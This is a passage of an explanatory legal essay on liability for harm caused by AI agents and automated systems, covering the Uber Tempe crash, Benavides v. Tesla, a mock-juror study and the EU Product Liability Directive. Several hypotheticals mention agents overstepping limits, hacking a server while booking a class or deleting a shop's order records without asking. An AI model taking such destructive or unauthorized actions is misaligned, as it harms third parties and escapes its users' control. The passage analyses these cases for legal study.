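Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers from cases like this. An agent should get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how certain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court can check whether these features exist more easily than it can judge whether a model's output was reasonable.

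The analogy with contractors is more convincing about the user than about the developer. When a human contractor does something careless, the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so Yao moves the liability to the company behind it, a step that needs its own argument. For joint planning, Yao argues that the company failed to include a safeguard. For drift, Yao relies on strict product liability, so the claim no longer depends on negligence. Yao acknowledges that the safeguards have limits, including that users tend to approve requests out of habit. A confirmation request would also be useless to a supervisor with 1.5 seconds to prevent a collision.

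### Hindsight and the harm that remains

Searching for an earlier mistake is dangerous because one will always turn up. Every accident follows a long series of decisions, and afterwards it is easy to imagine a different decision that would have prevented it. The outcome then depends largely on how much weight a court gives to earlier failures, as the opposite verdicts on Flight 447 illustrate.

Hindsight can change the result of the Hand formula. Suppose a precaution would add $10 to the cost of each delivery, and the chance of a $200,000 collision is 1 in 100,000 per delivery. The expected loss is $2 per delivery, so a reasonable company can skip the precaution. After a collision, a judge who knows what happened might estimate the chance at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then $20, and the same decision looks negligent.

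Htin considers hindsight a greater danger with AI than with older machines. An engineer can examine a broken bolt and say whether anyone should have noticed the crack. When nobody can reconstruct why a model failed, a court may infer carelessness from the accident alone. Records made before the accident partly solve this problem. If a company wrote down its estimate of the risk and its reasons for rejecting a precaution, a judge can check them against the incident reports available at the time. Such records also make it harder for the company to claim afterwards that it thought the risk was tiny.

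Some versions of the earlier-fault argument are too broad because they hold that anyone who deploys an agent, knowing it may do harm, has accepted responsibility for whatever happens. Everyone who drives knows that careful drivers sometimes injure people, but courts do not treat the decision to drive as negligent. A rule that makes a company pay because it knowingly created a risk, even one worth taking, is a form of strict liability. There may be good reasons to adopt such a rule, but a judge who applied it as negligence would be changing the law without saying so.

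Commentators remain divided. The UK taskforce is confident that the common law can adapt. A Solicitors Journal comparison of the British and Singaporean papers reports that no court appears to have decided a case directly on point, and raises the question of what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot really predict. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees remaining gaps in liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers.

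The two sides are partly talking about different accidents. In the worked example, a company that took no precautions would injure 12 cyclists a year. Someone who attributed every collision to an earlier fault would be right about the nine that were avoidable and wrong about the other three. While these agents are new, avoidable accidents may well be the larger group, because many deployers have not yet taken even the cheap precautions. As they do, nobody will be at fault for a growing share of the remaining accidents.

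### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has legislated on a small part of this problem. Its *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant succeeding with the defence. Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt a little over 800 Canadian dollars.

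Business groups opposing the bill worried that it might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted law addresses this by expressly preserving other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether someone else was at fault. Claimants must still prove every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill did nothing to make this easier.

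The argument that California forbids differs little from the ones it permits. The company that supplied Alice's agent could not defend itself there by saying that the agent decided by itself to hack the server. But it could use much the same evidence to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen a hack in the course of booking a class. The ban would help the cyclist even less, because the robot's developer could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and the deployer could still argue that the supervisor should have been quicker.

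## Who is blamed when the supervisor could not have acted

A supervisor who had no time to prevent an accident has a good defence to a negligence claim, but people may blame them anyway. The supervisor may lose their job or face a criminal charge, and jurors may assign them a share of the fault that belongs to somebody else.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a supervisor blamed for harm they could not have prevented to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, and often that of its designers and managers, because the supervisor takes the blame.

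### The evidence for moral crumple zones

Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from well-known accidents and the press coverage that followed. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining the cooling water. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

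Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447. American news reports in 2012 focused on the pilots' confusion, and one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing the speed sensors on that model. Elish also points out that when regulators certify an autopilot, they count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the pilot's failure is the only malfunction they recognise.

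Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands in quick succession. The machine wrongly reported that it had not delivered a dose. The press blamed the computer, partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident. The later history of Flight 447 fits this, since a French court convicted the companies 17 years after the crash.

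These cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Elish chose them to illustrate the concept and studied public perceptions, not legal liability. The operators in both main examples made mistakes, and Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. Headlines can't establish whether the operators took more blame than they deserved.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elish, writing before the investigation was complete, saw this driver as a likely moral crumple zone.

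The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
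| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. |
| 1.5 | The software returns to "other", places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second. |
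| About 1 | The driver looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph. |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

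Uber added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the driver when the suppression began. If the danger remained after that second but the maximum braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system active, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

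Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars.

### Why the driver was not blameless

Uber prohibited phone use, but the driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The driver looked down towards where the phone was for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes, the driver looked down 23 times. The driver told investigators that the tablet was the distraction, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

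The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's. A driver who first saw her then could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. A driver who saw her when the radar first detected her would have had 3.5 seconds to do so.

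The shorter figure leaves little margin, since drivers in the motorway simulator described earlier took about 2 seconds to brake even with an alarm. But the car may not have needed to stop completely. In Volvo's simulation, the automatic brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car usually slowed enough for Herzberg to get out of the way. A driver who braked equally hard at that moment would have had about 2.5 seconds after the curve to react. Uber also told drivers to keep a foot above the brake pedal, which should have made them faster than people busy with another task.

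So both Uber and the driver were at fault, and Uber's carelessness does not excuse the driver's. But Uber's design made sense only if the driver noticed danger before the software detected it. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded no alarm for the first second, so even an excellent driver who relied on the alarm would have hit Herzberg.

Uber also had reason to expect distraction. Automation complacency was a well-known problem, and in under a year Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy through occasional checks of driver-facing cameras. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber usually checked the videos only after someone reported a problem, so nobody knows how many other drivers broke the policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

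### What happened to the driver and to Uber

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law prevents litigants from using its reports in a claim for damages.

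Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. Within days of the crash, Elish notes, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors were still considering the driver's case that November, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

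Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off the driver. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's safety systems on and no longer suppressed emergency braking.

The difference in criminal treatment is not necessarily unjust. Watching television while responsible for a moving car is an obvious lapse by one person. Uber's failures came from many decisions by different people, and several of those decisions had respectable technical reasons. But Arizona prosecuted only the driver, so no criminal court examined the decisions that made one driver's inattention so dangerous. Elish's concept fits this case in a limited sense, since the driver deserved blame but others did too.

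### Dividing fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a company. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

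In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides Tesla's share into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee had already settled separately.

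Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, reports that McGee admitted to speeding, reaching for the phone and disregarding traffic signals. The verdict therefore shows how a jury divided responsibility when the supervisor was plainly careless, but gives little indication of what a jury would do if nobody had been careless.

The jury also did not have to find that Tesla was careless, because the victims' lawyers took only strict-liability claims to trial, arguing that the car was defective and its warnings inadequate. They said that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that the lawyers also criticised the name "Autopilot" as misleading,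 and describes the result as a warning to Tesla that blaming the driver may not persuade juries.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. The company has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

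The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, develops Tesla's argument. It contends that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also warns that cars that brake for objects outside their lane may stop for imaginary hazards and cause collisions behind them. Finally, it argues that companies will be reluctant to start offering safety features if courts punish them for not adding more.

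The point about the accelerator is a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked at the last moment. It is a weaker answer to the claims about road restrictions and cameras, because those measures could have worked before McGee reached for the phone. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might have watched more carefully. But people dropped their phones and looked for them long before Autopilot existed, so a jury could reasonably have decided either way.

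The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that Florida law rules them out where a manufacturer followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risks, or caused less of the harm than someone else. It also argues that the Constitution limits them here to the amount of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to $85 million. McGee's larger share of responsibility is not a very convincing argument by itself, because the percentages compare how responsible McGee and Tesla were for the crash, not how badly Tesla behaved.

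### What a share of the fault is worth

The percentages matter because courts use them to set compensation, and American states do this in different ways. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who is 10 percent at fault can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few states still apply, a victim who is at all at fault recovers nothing. Many states deduct smaller shares but refuse compensation to a victim whose share reaches 50 or 51 percent.

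These rules explain why the family of Benavides, a bystander, could recover from Tesla when a driver in McGee's position often could not. As the Marquette commentator points out, most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and in most states a driver who was 67 percent responsible would collect nothing.

States also differ over what each defendant owes. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. If the damages are $100,000 and a company is 20 percent at fault and a penniless user 80 percent, the victim gets $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the company, which may then try to recover the user's share from the user. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault. Tesla owed only its 33 percent share of the $129 million in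 compensatory damages, but under full joint and several liability the victims could have pursued it for the whole amount.

Blaming a supervisor can cost the victim money. If damages are $100,000 and jurors move 30 percentage points of fault from a company to a supervising user who cannot pay, proportionate liability reduces the victim's compensation by $30,000. The effect is smaller when the supervisor is an employee, because the employer is usually vicariously liable for the employee's share.

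### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame humans more than machines. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite one in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In November 2026, they reported an experiment on where any blame jurors place on the AI itself, which can't pay, goes when a court tells them to leave the AI out.

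The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, for a total of 398 records. Every accident caused a $100,000 loss and involved a victim, a user who had given an AI a task, and the company that had developed and deployed the AI.

In the accident most like the deletion of order records discussed earlier, the owner of an electronics shop shares a server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The shop owner ignores two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The neighbour asks an AI to fix the restaurant's slow website but doesn't mention the shop's data. The AI finds that the server is full, assumes that old orders are irrelevant and deletes them without asking.

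The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI.
2. The researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
3. The researchers taught them rules for converting fault into compensation, and they divided it once more while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive. A randomly chosen third learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability. The others learned one rule with a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability.

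In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both accidents, or 36 percent, assigned some fault to the AI in at least one accident. Participants assigned it some fault in 97 of the 389 records that passed the checks. Those who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use in daily life were hardly more likely to blame the AI. Some seemed to think it had behaved carelessly. One gave it 65 percent of the fault in the shop case because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone.

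Three participants who judged an accident involving a leaked manuscript all began by assigning 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then had to reassign the AI's 15 percent. The table shows their new divisions and what the victim could recover under comparative negligence.

| Victim / company / user (%) | All defendants can pay | User cannot pay, proportionate liability | User cannot pay, joint and several liability |
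|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second divided it roughly in proportion to the existing shares. The third reduced the company's share and increased the victim's and user's combined share by more than the AI had held. Under the third division, the victim would recover $15,000 less than under the first if everyone could pay, and $25,000 less if the user had no money and each defendant owed only its own share.

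The study gives two estimates of how often the second participant shifted blame onto the victim or user, because the answer depends on how the AI's share should be reassigned. If the company should take over the entire share, as an employer does for an employee, blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of 97 records, or 73 percent. It went only to the victim in 23 records, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. If the share should instead be divided proportionally, as many American courts do when a defendant is insolvent, the victim or user received more than that division would give them in 26 of 95 records, or 27 percent. The second estimate leaves out two records in which the AI had received all the fault.

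The lower estimate is better evidence that people changed their view of who was at fault, because it excludes shifts that come from making the remaining percentages add up to 100. The higher estimate depends on the moral judgement that the company should answer for everything its AI does, a judgement Nguyen and colleagues do not fully endorse. On either view, a lower payment leaves the victim worse off.

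A small shift in blame can matter far more under contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault. All three victims in the table would recover nothing under this rule, because each was partly at fault from the start. But suppose a juror first assigns 50 percent of the fault to the company, 30 percent to the user, 20 percent to the AI and none to the victim, then gives the victim 5 percent after learning that the AI can't be at fault. The victim's compensation would fall from $100,000 to $95,000 under comparative negligence and to zero under contributory negligence.

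Participants could see such consequences in the third phase but rarely changed their findings to avoid them. Their answers crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not learned the threshold rule. One participant reduced the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, which raised the victim's payment from nothing to $51,000. People who explained such changes cited the facts of the case and did not mention the money.

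The study has limits. Participants read one-paragraph stories alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and must deliberate. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 people quit before finishing, so they were not a typical jury pool. The estimates of shifting blame come from only 74 people. No comparison group divided the fault twice while keeping the option of blaming the AI, so some of the shift may just be people changing their minds. The researchers wrote carelessness into every story, so the results do not show whether jurors would invent fault if everyone had been careful.

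### Letting the victim collect from any careless defendant

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that a court cannot divide into separate injuries. As the last column of the table shows, victims would then no longer lose money when jurors shift blame from a company to a user who cannot pay. Nevada and Oregon normally use proportionate liability but already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

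One objection to joint and several liability is that a company with 1 percent of the fault might have to pay nearly all the damages. Jurors who know this might find a little fault in an innocent company so that the victim gets paid. The researchers think jurors are unlikely to do this, since teaching participants about the rule raised the proportion who blamed the company by only 0.6 percentage points. The uncertainty around that estimate ranges from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so a modest effect remains possible. Jurors who had met an injured victim might also be more tempted to blame the company than people reading a short story.

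The proposal would not help when jurors shift the blame only to the victim, as they did in 23 of the 97 records, because courts would still deduct the victim's share. It would not help the cyclist in the hypothetical collision either, because joint and several liability determines how much a liable defendant must pay, and the cyclist has not yet found a liable defendant.

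## Product liability: proving a defect instead of carelessness

A cyclist who cannot show that anyone was careless might still win under strict product liability by showing that the robot was defective. How much this helps depends on how a defect is defined. Under one common definition, proving a defect is close to proving that the producer was careless.

### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its design, as when one robot in 1,000 leaves the factory with a loose sensor. The producer is liable even if no inspection could have found the fault. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every robot of that model has it. A product has a warning defect if it lacks instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe.

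Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, but software seldom has them because every copy is the same. The cyclist's lawyer could argue that the developer designed the robot to avoid people, so a robot that swerved into a cyclist departed from its design. But the developer trained the model and installed it in every robot exactly as planned, so a court would probably treat the argument as a complaint about the design.

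### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test helps the cyclist, because people expect delivery robots not to swerve into them, and the cyclist doesn't have to show that anyone could have built a better robot. But people may have no settled expectations about how a complicated machine should perform in an emergency. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court reserved the test for cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. And if robots hit people often enough for it to be widely known, a producer could argue that the public now expects occasional collisions.

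The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Under the version in the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of product liability law, the claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and show that omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. States differ over which test they use. California allows either, and requires the producer to justify the design once the claimant shows that it caused the injury.

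The risk-utility calculation is much the same as the Learned Hand formula. In the fleet example from the section on negligence, a robot without automatic brakes has a defective design, but one that has them and slows down near cycle lanes does not. The three cyclists a year whom the fleet still injures will lose in product liability, as they did in negligence, because nobody can name a further precaution worth its cost.

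In a defect claim, the court still judges the robot and not the developer's conduct, so the cyclist needn't find out who made which decision. A shop that sold the robot may also be liable, although it had no part in the design. But if the developer weighed the foreseeable risks properly, its design will usually pass the defect test.

An alternative design is also harder to identify for a learned model than for a machine with a missing guard. An expert might have to retrain the model, then show that the new version avoids this swerve without causing others. Suppose this work costs $150,000 and the cyclist has a 50 percent chance of winning $200,000. The expected award is $100,000, so the claim isn't worth bringing. Proposing a brake or a lower top speed would be cheaper, if either would have prevented the collision.

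### Is impossible vigilance a design defect?

The robot's developer would probably describe the supervisor as a safety feature. The cyclist could reply that a safety feature that takes 5 seconds to work is too slow when collisions take 1.5. Tschider (2024) makes this argument more generally in *Humans Outside the Loop*, writing that "humans have become the safety in otherwise unsafe systems". Producers have long blamed human error when sued over a product, and Tschider argues that adding a supervisor gives them more opportunities to do so. At worst, the supervisor prevents anyone from examining whether the technology was safe.

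The risk-utility test can account for this if the court realistically estimates what supervisors achieve. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a year that would each cause a $20,000 loss. The developer could spend $500,000 a year on a safeguard that blocks 90 percent of them.

| Share of dangerous actions the supervisor stops | Annual loss without the safeguard | Loss the safeguard prevents | Worth $500,000? |
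|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (the developer's assumption) | $100,000 | $90,000 | No |
| 33% (the rate for constant automation in the flight simulation) | $1,340,000 | $1,206,000 | Yes |

The developer's design is therefore reasonable only if people are far more attentive than the experiments suggest. A claimant with good evidence about human attention could show a defect without explaining how the model works.

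The main counter-argument is that a clear warning is enough. The American Law Institute took roughly this view in its earlier summary, from 1965, which said that a seller may assume people will follow a warning, and that a product is not defective if it is safe when they do. There are good reasons for this view. Chainsaws are useful although they require constant care, and a producer can't stand beside every user. If courts ignored warnings, companies might have to withhold useful machines until they needed no supervision.

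But this argument requires the product to be safe when people follow the warning. The robot's supervisor obeyed an instruction to watch the screen, and the robot hit the cyclist anyway. A warning not to exceed 1 metre a second near bicycles would have been more useful, and a deployer that ignored it would have been careless. The argument is stronger when the supervisor had plenty of time to intervene but looked away, though the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* still held the manufacturer partly responsible in such a case.

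Automation complacency is harder to classify. A supervisor could notice any particular error, but few people can stay alert enough to notice nearly all of them. The 1998 summary favors producers less here, because a warning does not excuse a producer from adopting a safer design that is reasonably available. A warning to the supervisor also does nothing for a cyclist who never saw it or agreed to the risk.

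### Is AI software a product in the United States?

A delivery robot is plainly a product, but the software agent that deleted the order records may not be. American courts have traditionally applied strict product liability to physical goods and treated software as a service or information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product.

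Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that the design of its chatbot app, Character.AI, had contributed to his death. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. This was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed it. The distinction may be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots, because an action such as deleting a database does not express an idea.

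The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes technology-specific laws in general. He argues that existing tort law can already govern AI, that legislators can't predict how technology will develop, and that large companies tend to shape new rules to their own advantage.

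Conway's ruling gives Dickinson some support, since Conway let the claims proceed without a new statute. But product liability is mostly state law, and courts may take many years to reach a consistent answer. A statute that only classified software as a product would also carry less of the risk Dickinson describes than one that set rules for how developers build it.

### The EU's new definition of a defect

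The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, expressly makes software a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left products marketed on that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

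According to the recitals of the European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024, the version sent to the EU institutions for signature), software counts as a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but do not create rules themselves. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

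Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, and the victim doesn't have to identify an alternative design. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. The recitals add that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The injury lawyers at APIL worried about the argument that a system's later learning might break the chain of causation, and the recitals address it fairly directly.

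The recitals also strongly support treating a product as defective if it requires vigilance that people cannot sustain. Under them, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a user's lack of concentration counts as foreseeable behaviour that the manufacturer has to allow for, if the resulting misuse is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". This would probably protect a claim if the supervisor's attention had drifted after hours of uneventful watching, but it might not if the supervisor was streaming television, like the driver in Tempe.

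Under another recital, a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when its internet connection fails. The cyclist could argue by analogy that a robot should remain safe when its supervisor responds too slowly.

If the robot is defective, the supervisor's mistakes do not reduce what the developer owes the cyclist, because the directive forbids courts to reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from that third party under national law. The injured person's own fault can reduce the award, so a driver hurt while supervising their own car may receive less than a bystander would.

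### Getting evidence and using presumptions

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier by letting a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. But the defendant may have to compile new documents and present technical material in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of logs.

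The court must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them. It presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a rule requiring it to keep logs;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

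Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It also presumes a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure of evidence. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of this difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

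The cyclist would probably argue that the robot obviously malfunctioned. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a robot that swerves into a cyclist for no apparent reason looks similar. If the robot swerved to avoid a child who had run into its path, the malfunction is far less obvious.

The presumption for difficult cases would probably not help the cyclists in the earlier example prove that the software update was to blame. The botched update caused 30 of the 100 collisions, but the logs did not show which ones, and a 30 percent chance is hard to call "likely". The cyclists would do better to argue that a robot that swerves into people is defective whatever the cause, because they might then not need to show which collisions the update caused.

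### The developer's defences and later updates

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence suited goods that did not change after leaving the factory. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, a software update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates.

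If the developer sells a safe robot in 2027 and sends an update in 2029 that makes it swerve, the developer is liable for the resulting injuries. According to the recitals, the same applies if a learning algorithm under the developer's control creates the defect. But if the developer supplies a safety update and the robot's owner doesn't install it, the developer should not be liable for that omission. The cyclist would then have to show that the deployer was negligent, unless the deployer also counts as a manufacturer because it substantially modified the robot before putting it into service or presented itself as the maker by using its own brand.

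The development risk defence protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. If a published test would have revealed the robot's flaw, the defence fails even if the developer had never heard of the test. This is stricter than negligence, which depends only on what a reasonable developer would have known, but it still excuses manufacturers for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

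Countries can differ on this defence. In *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report that Finland's draft law leaves it out, while Germany, Sweden and several others keep it. A developer could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect if the robot hit someone in Helsinki, but not if it hit someone in Berlin.

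### Which losses the directive covers

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Compensation for these losses includes their financial consequences, such as lost earnings. The directive has no minimum amount for property damage, so claimants no longer have to bear €500 themselves (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

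| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist's treatment and lost earnings | Yes | They result from personal injury |
| A bicycle the cyclist also uses for paid work | Yes | Its use is not exclusively professional |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes | The data are private, though a free backup may mean there is no financial loss |
| A freelancer's contact list of friends and clients | No | Any professional use excludes data |
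| A company's deleted order records | No | The victim is a company, and the data are professional |
| Private documents that an agent makes public | No | A leak is not destruction or corruption |
| An unwanted sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs | No | The loss is purely economic |

The directive thus covers a freelancer's bicycle that is used partly for work, but not a contact list used the same way. According to the recitals, compensating people for data with any professional use might produce too many lawsuits. That worry is understandable, but the rule excludes much of the harm that software agents are likely to do. The rental firms in the PocketOS incident could not have claimed under the directive, even if they had been in Europe and Cursor had been plainly defective.

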